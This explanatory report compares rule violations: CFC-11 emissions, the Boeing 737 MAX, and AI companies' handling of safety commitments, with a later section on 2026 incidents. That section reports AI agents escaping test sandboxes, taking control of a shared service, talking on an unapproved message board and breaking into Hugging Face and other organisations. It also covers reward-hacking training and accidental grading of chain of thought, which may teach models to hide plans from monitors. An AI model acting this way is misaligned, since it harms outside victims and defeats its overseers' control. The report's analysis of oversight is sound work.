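CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make foam. It destroys ozone, and the Montreal Protocol required countries to end production by 2010 (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*). Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, but those leaks should shrink over time. In 2018 American scientists reported that global emissions were rising instead.

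Rigby and colleagues looked for the source in air samples. At stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan, CFC-11 levels jumped whenever polluted air blew over, and the jumps grew after 2012. Stations outside Asia recorded patterns consistent with falling emissions nearby, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. The team then used weather data to simulate how the pollution had traveled. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers wrote that most of the increase came from in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces.

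They estimated that eastern China emitted about 7,000 metric tons a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This was 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, which implies a global increase of about 11,700 to 17,500 tons a year. This range makes it hard to tell how much came from elsewhere, and the monitoring network was too sparse to find the other sources.

The measurements also can't show how much CFC-11 the factories made. Foam traps most of the gas and releases it over decades, so new production was probably larger than the rise in emissions. The study couldn't determine which industry was responsible, but other investigators had reported that Chinese foam makers were using the chemical. The Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal plants.

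Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021) estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 ± 1,000 tons in 2019, compared with 7,200 ± 1,500 tons a year before 2013. Adding the earlier increase to the pre-2013 figure gives a peak of roughly 14,000 tons a year, so emissions had fallen by nearly two-thirds by 2019. The 2019 and pre-2013 ranges overlap, so emissions had returned to about their old level and may or may not have dropped below it.

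It is harder to tell who violated the protocol on purpose. A factory that secretly makes a chemical its country banned years ago almost certainly knows what it is doing. But the protocol binds governments, and air samples can't show whether Chinese officials knew. If they didn't, China's own breach was accidental, a failure to police its factories. The rapid fall suggests the government could stop most of the production once it tried, but officials could earlier have been either unaware of it or indifferent to it.

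### What Boeing told its regulator

At the end of 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 airliner. Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the result, the 737 MAX, in March 2017. It amended an existing certificate because the MAX was the 12th aircraft derived from the original 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

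Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, so Boeing had a commercial reason to persuade the FAA that the MAX handled like earlier 737s. One important difference was MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS shortly after takeoff. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

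The committee blamed production pressure, faulty design assumptions and a "culture of concealment", among other things. Of these three, only concealment implies an intent to mislead.

MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, so one bad reading was enough to trigger it. Boeing also misjudged how quickly pilots would respond, according to Business Jet Traveler. Engineers can make both mistakes in good faith. But the committee found that people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, and that the company dismissed those concerns or did too little about them (AirInsight, 2020). That conduct is closer to recklessness, though how reckless it was depends on what the warnings said and who received them.

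The evidence of deception comes partly from the same committee. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) listed "deception by the company" separately from Boeing's engineering failures. Democratic staff wrote the report (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*), and a committee doesn't have to prove its findings to a jury.

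Boeing's admission in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department is stronger evidence that two of its technical pilots deceived the FAA about MCAS. They had learned that the software could operate at much lower speeds than the FAA's training experts believed, and they didn't correct the mistake. The FAA then left MCAS out of its report on what MAX pilots needed to learn. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

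The company has admitted to deceiving the FAA about pilot training, which is much narrower than admitting that it knowingly sold a dangerous aircraft. An honest account might have led to better training, which might have saved one or both flights, but it would not have given MCAS a second sensor.

### Who gained, who knew and who found out

| Case | Who gained | What managers knew | How it came out | Time until then |
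|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The company, over carmakers that met the limits honestly | The company admitted a conspiracy; prosecutors charged senior managers | University researchers tested cars on the road | About 5 years from the first sales, then 18 months of false explanations |
| Insulin gene | The laboratory, for a short time | Both laboratory heads knew by early March 1977 | A reporter | About 8 months |
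| CFC-11 | Producers, mostly unidentified | Unknown | Scientists measured the air | About 5 years |
| 737 MAX | Boeing, until the crashes | Boeing admitted deception by two technical pilots; what senior managers knew is disputed | Two crashes and the inquiries that followed | 19 months from approval to the first crash |

The violations could be tempting at the time without benefiting the violators in the long run. Volkswagen and Boeing lost billions of dollars, and UCSF lost the race to make human insulin. But each got something early, such as sales or a head start, and would face the consequences only later and only if somebody found out.

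Companies that follow the rules lose out even when the cheater is eventually punished. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an official said at Volkswagen's sentencing that emission standards "ensure a level playing field for companies that play by the rules". The standards failed to do this while Volkswagen was selling its rigged cars, from model year 2009 to 2016. A carmaker that saw Volkswagen's powerful diesel cars pass the test would have had to conclude either that its own engineers were worse or that Volkswagen was cheating.

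A rival is sometimes well placed to tell whether a competitor broke the rules, because it knows how hard the work is. Other scientists who cloned genes could see that UCSF had been surprisingly fast. But speed alone is weak evidence of a violation, because the fastest group would surprise its competitors even if everyone followed the rules.

### Does outside measurement catch more than self-reporting?

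No violator in these cases made a full report before outsiders raised the matter. Rutter came closest, with a phone call that he intended to keep informal. Outsiders exposed Volkswagen and the CFC-11 producers by measuring gases that the violations released, which they could sample without anyone's permission.

Yet the test that Volkswagen cheated for years was also a measurement, and it failed because the company knew exactly what the test would look like. The university researchers succeeded because they measured the cars in conditions that the software was not written to recognize as a test. A regulator that relies on a fixed, published test may therefore learn only how a product behaves during that test, even if its own staff run it.

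Measurements are also poor evidence of intent. Volkswagen could still blame a technical fault after the road tests, and the air samples can't show what Chinese officials knew. In the UCSF and Boeing cases, evidence of what people knew came from letters, notes and the company's admission.

Nobody outside UCSF could have detected pBR322 in a test tube there, and no instrument would have revealed what two Boeing pilots had failed to mention, but insiders knew in both cases. The head of UCSF's safety committee first heard of the breach in May 1977, through a technician in Rutter's laboratory. When outsiders can't detect a violation, regulators depend on people like that technician, and on those people having someone to tell.

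Checking paperwork is a weaker way to detect violations. Soon after the UCSF story broke, an environmental group found that the NIH had no signed agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a Harvard biologist who openly considered the dangers of recombinant DNA imaginary. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA funding for five months. Investigators later concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules throughout, and Cook-Deegan blames Thomas, Harvard and the NIH for the missing document.

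Famous cases also make self-reporting look worse than it is. Suppose companies break a rule 100 times in a year. They report and fix 70 of the breaches themselves, outsiders discover 10, and 20 remain hidden. Self-reporting revealed seven times as many breaches as outsiders did, but the 10 will produce the headlines and trials, so someone who studies only those will conclude that companies never report themselves. Aviation, which protects people who report their own errors, has many unremarkable self-reports.

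For the same reason, the four cases can't show how often competitors cheat or whether competition causes them to. Other carmakers faced the same emission limits, and other laboratories also wanted the insulin gene. To measure the effect of competition, a researcher would have to compare firms that faced more and less of it, including firms that kept the rules. Cook-Deegan's history of recombinant DNA gives a rough idea of what a wider sample might look like. He knew of no violations of the original voluntary pause and just two violations of the NIH guidelines, though he could count only discovered violations.

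### How compliance returned

The CFC-11 emissions fell fastest. Scientists reported the rise in 2018, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level. The Chinese government had power over the factories and a reason to use it once other countries could detect the emissions. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* used the same kind of measurement that had exposed the problem, so nobody had to rely on China's own account of the improvement.

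Volkswagen's case took longer and required prosecutors. Besides paying fines, the company accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor. It also had to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had revealed its cheating, so software that cut emissions only during lab tests would no longer work.

Regulators had a faster remedy against Boeing because they could ground the aircraft, but they did so only after the second crash. The speed of this remedy depends on the regulator's willingness to use it, and the FAA had recently approved the aircraft partly on the basis of Boeing's assurances.

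In the UCSF case, the rule soon changed: the NIH certified the vector pBR322 in July 1977, so researchers who wanted to use it no longer had any reason to break the rule. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if the guidelines had been more burdensome or looked scientifically doubtful.

The second known violation of the guidelines met a much harsher response. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy without his university's approval. He had told both patients he would not use it. Cline resigned as head of his department, and the NIH ended several of his grants and made him attach its findings to new grant applications for three years. His conduct was worse, since he experimented on people and lied to them. But the NIH had also closed the UCSF case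 without seeing the letters and notes that later persuaded a judge the UCSF researchers had knowingly broken the rules.

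## Have AI companies kept their safety promises?

Researchers who score AI companies on their public disclosures have found that the leading companies can document most of what they promised the White House in 2023. The same companies have since weakened some of their most demanding promises, especially the promise to stop development if a model becomes too dangerous. Critics accuse OpenAI of breaking its commitments outright, and California sued it in November 2026, but no court has ruled on the accusations.

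### What the scores measure

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models, to report what the models can and can't do, and to protect model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

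The companies scored 53 percent on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public proof that the company had kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights.

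High scores can mislead too. The commitment to label AI-made sound and images had the highest average, 92 percent, partly because half the companies made no models that produce either and so passed automatically. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as success and that companies publish it, for example six months after signing.

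The promise companies made at Seoul in 2024 to publish a safety framework is easier to check. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted 20 signatories, including four that joined after the summit, but only 12 companies with published frameworks. At least eight signatories therefore had not published one at that point.

Companies could also promise more than they do in the twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored the frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from every framework would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. These scores measure what companies have promised, not whether they have kept their promises.

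Seven experts graded nine companies on their conduct more broadly for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. No company got more than a C+, and DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI failed. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) covers the same review, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

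| Company | White House commitments with public proof, end of 2024 | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Meta | 67% | D+ (1.32) |

The graders judged the companies against an ideal of good practice, not against their own promises, so the columns don't show that the companies got worse between 2024 and 2026. Mistral failed even though it has published no framework that it could have broken. Anthropic came first, although the graders criticized it for retreating from a promise.

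The graders relied mostly on public documents and had to assume that official reports were true. The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. One of its indicators rewards companies that endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, a policy position that no company had promised to take. The panel included the founder of Encode, the advocacy group whose general counsel has accused OpenAI of breaking its framework.

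### The accusations against OpenAI

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is unresolved. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model's safety report, shows that OpenAI rated the model "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model reached that threshold. The company then chose the more lenient reading of what the rating required.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, as OpenAI's reading of its framework required. As Nolan reported, the group pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI committed no violation if its reading was right and its tests were sound. Under the critics' reading, the breach was at least reckless, because OpenAI knew what safeguards it was leaving out and that its tests for autonomy were only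 proxies. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A later accusation depends less on interpretation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to match the new laws. It sets risk tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. Every new model is supposed to receive a tier from one to three in each category, which then determines the safeguards, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune. The Midas Project found no tiers in the safety reports for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, or GPT-6 Astra in September.

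OpenAI denies any violation. It evaluated these models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It says the new document explains how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project objects that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control, the risk that had caused the most alarm that summer.

OpenAI may have assigned a tier even where its public report doesn't list one. If its files contain dated assignments, the only remaining question is whether it had to publish them. If they don't, OpenAI didn't follow its own framework, however good its other tests were. The same omission in three releases looks like policy rather than a mistake, so any breach would probably stem from how OpenAI chose to interpret its obligations. The attorney general could settle much of this by asking for the assignments.

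Companies can also reduce their legal risk by promising less in the document that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about how Anthropic uses models internally. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break a promise in the stronger policy without breaking the compliance framework. That would circumvent a law meant to hold companies to their safety plans, although a company may lawfully choose what its plan contains.

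Promises about internal use matter because a model can be dangerous before it is released. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before development can continue. OpenAI later rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

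If the July models were already at the Critical level, OpenAI may have broken its promise before it had rated them. The Future of Life Institute reported that outside testers finished testing an OpenAI model only after the company had already used it widely in-house. A company that uses a model this way before testing is finished can pass a threshold without knowing it. The violation would be accidental if the company had no reason to expect the result, and reckless if earlier tests had shown that the threshold was close.

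California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has made a more serious charge, that OpenAI was reckless. He opened a formal investigation in September and then demanded further answers about other incidents and risks, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

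According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also alleges in his complaint that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. He wants the court to order changes and take the profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. This may affect how much OpenAI is to blame, but other companies' failures don't show that OpenAI's statements were accurate.

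The suit relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta could therefore win without proving that OpenAI broke its Preparedness Framework, and a victory might not settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. But a lawsuit can give the state access to internal files, and in the insulin case such files revealed far more than the first investigations had.

### Promises that companies changed

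Companies have changed their safety promises more often than they have been caught breaking them. An early example involves Anthropic's safety levels, which start at ASL-1 and require stronger protection as models become more dangerous. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not fully defined ASL-4.

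An Anthropic spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The company later added that its current policy sets capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had also originally promised "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model is nearing a threshold, but those were still missing.

By Anthropic's account, this was a rule revision because the company changed the policy seven months before the release. But a revision is meant to give others notice, and Anthropic gave very little. The main list of policy changes on its website did not mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise. Readers had to find this change in a linked document comparing the old and new wording.

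Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to pause unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The third version replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do. This too was a revision rather than a violation, because Anthropic published the change and its critics have not shown that the old policy already required a pause.

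Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a reason that would support the change. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Amodei also says Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely, but thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognize that point.

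OpenAI had already added a similar condition to its Preparedness Framework in 2025, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The Future of Life Institute's graders found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. They wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

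The idea behind these conditions is sensible, because a dangerous model adds less risk when another company already has an equally dangerous one on the market. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from a British research center, notes that six companies consider risk in this way and that measuring added risk is often appropriate.

But the added risks can accumulate. Suppose one company releases a model with weak safeguards and creates 10 units of risk. Four rivals then weaken their own safeguards, and each adds only two units because criminals can already use the first model. Each rival can truthfully call its contribution small, yet together they raise the risk from 10 units to 18.

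A developer that promises to hold back only while its rivals do avoids being the only one to keep a rule, which is the worst outcome for a player in both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. But one careless release can free all the other companies from their promises, even if it was an honest mistake.

Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes two critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep funding a company whose promises reduce its returns. The revisions fit this prediction, but they also fit Amodei's explanation, since a company that honestly came to believe that pausing alone was useless would have made the same change. Under either explanation, a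 promise that a company can rewrite when it becomes inconvenient gives rivals little assurance.

### Two costly delays

Companies have also held back models when no published promise clearly required it. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president, told British MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment", meaning that its behavior did not match what its developers intended. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, he offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

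OpenAI's decision to give up the upgrade is some evidence that it keeps its safety promises, because it had paid to develop the upgrade and its competitors remained free to release theirs. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so its customers still had a leading model. A model that refuses too few dangerous requests is also a legal and commercial liability, particularly for a company under investigation. OpenAI might have made the same decision purely to protect itself.

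On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted at least six more weeks to protect its weights and improve alignment. It was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens already moved, and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

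The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work during that time. The aim is to slow a cycle in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* added that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly.

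Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models trail by six to twelve months. If "a few months" means three, a leader that waits six weeks loses about half its lead over its nearest American rival and less than a quarter of its lead over China. On these figures, Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a weak argument against a six-week delay, and competition with other American companies is a much stronger one.

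Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that the announcement was mostly publicity. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, and had released updated versions of two leading models ten days before going public. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the day of the announcement, though the post concedes that this may have been because index funds had to buy them that day.

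The same post contains the best evidence that the delay was real. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, Anthropic had told investors that it was delaying training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights. It listed this among the risks to its business and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A company risks legal penalties if it makes a false statement in a prospectus, and a warning about lost progress is unlikely to attract buyers. So Anthropic probably did postpone something for the reason it gave, although it later presented an old decision as news.

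Amodei has also said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. If so, the company began the delay in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. It apparently preferred to remain free to decide case by case. Its rivals might value such restraint, but they could not rely on it when making their own plans.

### How to tell restraint from publicity

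A delay is weak evidence of restraint because AI companies often miss their dates for ordinary reasons. In 2024 Anthropic postponed an earlier model from that year to "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*, and Anthropic gave no safety reason. Pre-training takes months and tens of thousands of chips, so late equipment could also delay it. A company that has fallen behind schedule can describe the delay as caution.

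A company could make a delay harder to fake by giving its training schedule to an independent evaluator in advance. If it later announced a delay, the evaluator would know whether the original date had been real. The company would also have to state what must improve before training begins, and the evaluator would judge whether it had improved. Records of how the company's chips were used during the delay would show whether it had waited or had started the same work under another name.

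The 14-day rule needs a similar check because Anthropic decides which research makes models more capable and which makes them safer, and the same experiment can do both. An evaluator could examine a log of every project that used the new model during those 14 days. As for the model OpenAI scrapped, the most useful evidence would be the test results behind that decision and the standard the model failed. Outsiders could then see whether OpenAI held its next model to the same standard.

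A sacrifice is another useful sign if a company interested only in publicity would refuse to make it. Losing six weeks of progress qualifies if rivals keep working, but it matters much less if they are delayed too or if the company was short of chips anyway.

Anthropic has promised to admit people who could make these checks. In an essay in September, Amodei said independent evaluators would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They could publish their conclusions without editorial control, although the company could remove sensitive information. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that this was the only step Anthropic committed to take alone, and that any real slowdown still depended on others. OpenAI made the same commitment.

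Thezvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and according to Tech Trenches the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions may have been consistent with Amodei's promise, because he promised only not to remove findings for being unfavorable. Readers can't tell from a redaction why it was made, but an evaluator can state whether the missing material would have changed its conclusions without revealing it.

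## Which AI safety rules have developers broken by accident?

Developers test new models for hacking skills before release, usually in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to have no internet connection. They switch off many safeguards to measure everything the model can do, so safety depends on keeping the sandbox closed and watching what happens inside it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both failed to do this, and their models broke into outside organizations' systems without permission. Neither company intended it, but people at OpenAI had seen warnings for weeks, so its breach is harder to call an accident.

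### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic used a contractor, Irregular, to build some of its hacking tests. The test instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models broke into three organizations this way, starting in April.

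Nobody at either company noticed until 23 July, when Anthropic began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident two days earlier. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that Anthropic's researchers had until then taken OpenAI's incident as proof that their own approach was safer. The two victims Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything either.

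The breaches occurred in 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the fact. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random sample of 1 percent of the runs would have had about a 6 percent chance of including any of the six, and a 10 percent sample would have had a 47 percent chance. Someone who checked the connection before the tests began could have found the fault at once, however rarely the models used it.

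Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, because it overlooked a set of records. Staff found the incident in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Anthropic then searched 481 million records, used an AI model to read the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same contractor, Irregular. Irregular also ran tests for Meta and Google, so a weakness in its procedures could affect several competitors at once.

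Anthropic's breach of isolation fits the definition of an accidental violation, since both companies apparently thought the machines were offline, but they still may not have taken enough care. Anthropic concedes that it had relied largely on one layer of defense, the setup of the test environment. Under a negligence standard like the EU's, a regulator could ask why nobody had tested that setup.

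### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had closed its sandboxes to the internet, but it let models install software through a shared service that had internet access. The models used previously unknown flaws in that service to escape the sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report, staff had several chances to stop them.

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
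|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The message board was still not apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a hacking test whose agents were passing messages through the shared service | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
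| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of the service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked known weaknesses |
| 7 July | No new warning | Resumed the hacking tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in by an unknown AI agent | Asked Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

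The models were back on the internet on 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI took 11 days to notice the renewed escape, and Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The version it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved the software using what it learned from the attack.

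The tests were also badly designed for very persistent models, because staff gave the models no acceptable way to stop when they couldn't solve a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the best evidence for the California attorney general's charge that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI knew by then that its models had taken over part of its infrastructure, yet it restarted the tests within two days and without the monitor. In OpenAI's defense, staff had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, and the models escaped through a different one.

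It also matters what the people who approved restarting the tests knew. If they knew what colleagues had seen in May and June, they accepted a serious risk, and the violation was reckless. If nobody had told them, they may have made an honest mistake, but the company had still failed to pass on a warning. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, the breach was not a deliberate attack, but it could still have been reckless.

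### How quickly companies told others

Disclosure needs its own standard because a company that breaks a rule by accident can still choose to hide it. The time a company takes to discover a breach reflects the quality of its monitoring, while the time it then takes to tell the victims reflects its honesty and organization.

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, contacted the victims and Irregular on 27 July, and published its account on 30 July. Both companies responded quickly, but the public learned of the earlier warnings at OpenAI only from the technical report of 26 August, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported.

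The delay was longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June, the developer learned of it in August, and the government received a report on 10 September. The developer may have innocently failed to notice the access before August. It then knew for 10 to 40 days, depending on the date of discovery, before the government did. An investigation can justify some delay, but a company can warn a victim before it understands the whole incident.

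Outsiders sometimes report incidents before the developer does. In September, a group of AI researchers said they had evidence that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a popular software service in May, according to Hindustan Times.

Explanations given soon after an incident can be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had written that they believed the outside systems were part of a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its tests suggested that the models had disregarded strong evidence that the systems were real. The company said it had relied too heavily on the models' account of their beliefs, though it still thinks a properly closed sandbox would have prevented the incidents. The revision is a reason to treat early explanations as provisional, including those that suit the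 company, but not a reason to delay telling the victims.

### Accidental training on a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers read it to check whether a model is cheating or planning something harmful. Anthropic and OpenAI both try not to grade this reasoning during training, because a model that loses points for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out and follow it anyway. This safety norm comes from established practice, and both companies have reported breaking it by mistake.

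Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had used the reasoning after all. It traced the error to several wrong settings in code that had become messy over time. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, warns that such errors can make misconduct look unintentional. If developers train later models on an affected model's reasoning, those models may also learn to disguise their thoughts. But Redwood doesn't consider the errors typical of Anthropic's safety work. Anthropic's case that its models are safe did not depend much on readable reasoning, so protecting that reasoning had not been a top priority.

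OpenAI investigated its own errors and found no clear sign that they had made its models' reasoning less informative. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a Redwood researcher judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. The figure is a personal judgment, but the reviewer works outside OpenAI.

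Outsiders could not have noticed these errors, because they harmed nobody outside the companies and left no public trace. Both companies could probably have kept quiet without ever being questioned, so their disclosures are some evidence of good faith.

### Did competition cause these errors?

The best evidence that speed contributed to the break-ins comes from Anthropic's own account. The company writes that by spring 2026 it was producing training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice) faster than its systems could vet them. Some of these environments rewarded cheating, and Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove contributed to the break-ins.

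To test the idea, its researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model was willing to escape its sandbox and attack outside systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. The experiment supports a link between flawed training and break-ins, but it can't show how much the flaws contributed to the real break-ins.

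Both companies were in a hurry, but none of the evidence for this connects a rival's progress to a particular mistake. Hindustan Times reports that they filed paperwork for stock market listings in June, and that OpenAI researchers started a mathematics experiment after hearing rumors that Anthropic had already succeeded. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The companies' accounts of the open connection and of the restart on 7 July don't mention a deadline, although a company that expects lawsuits has good reason to leave one out.

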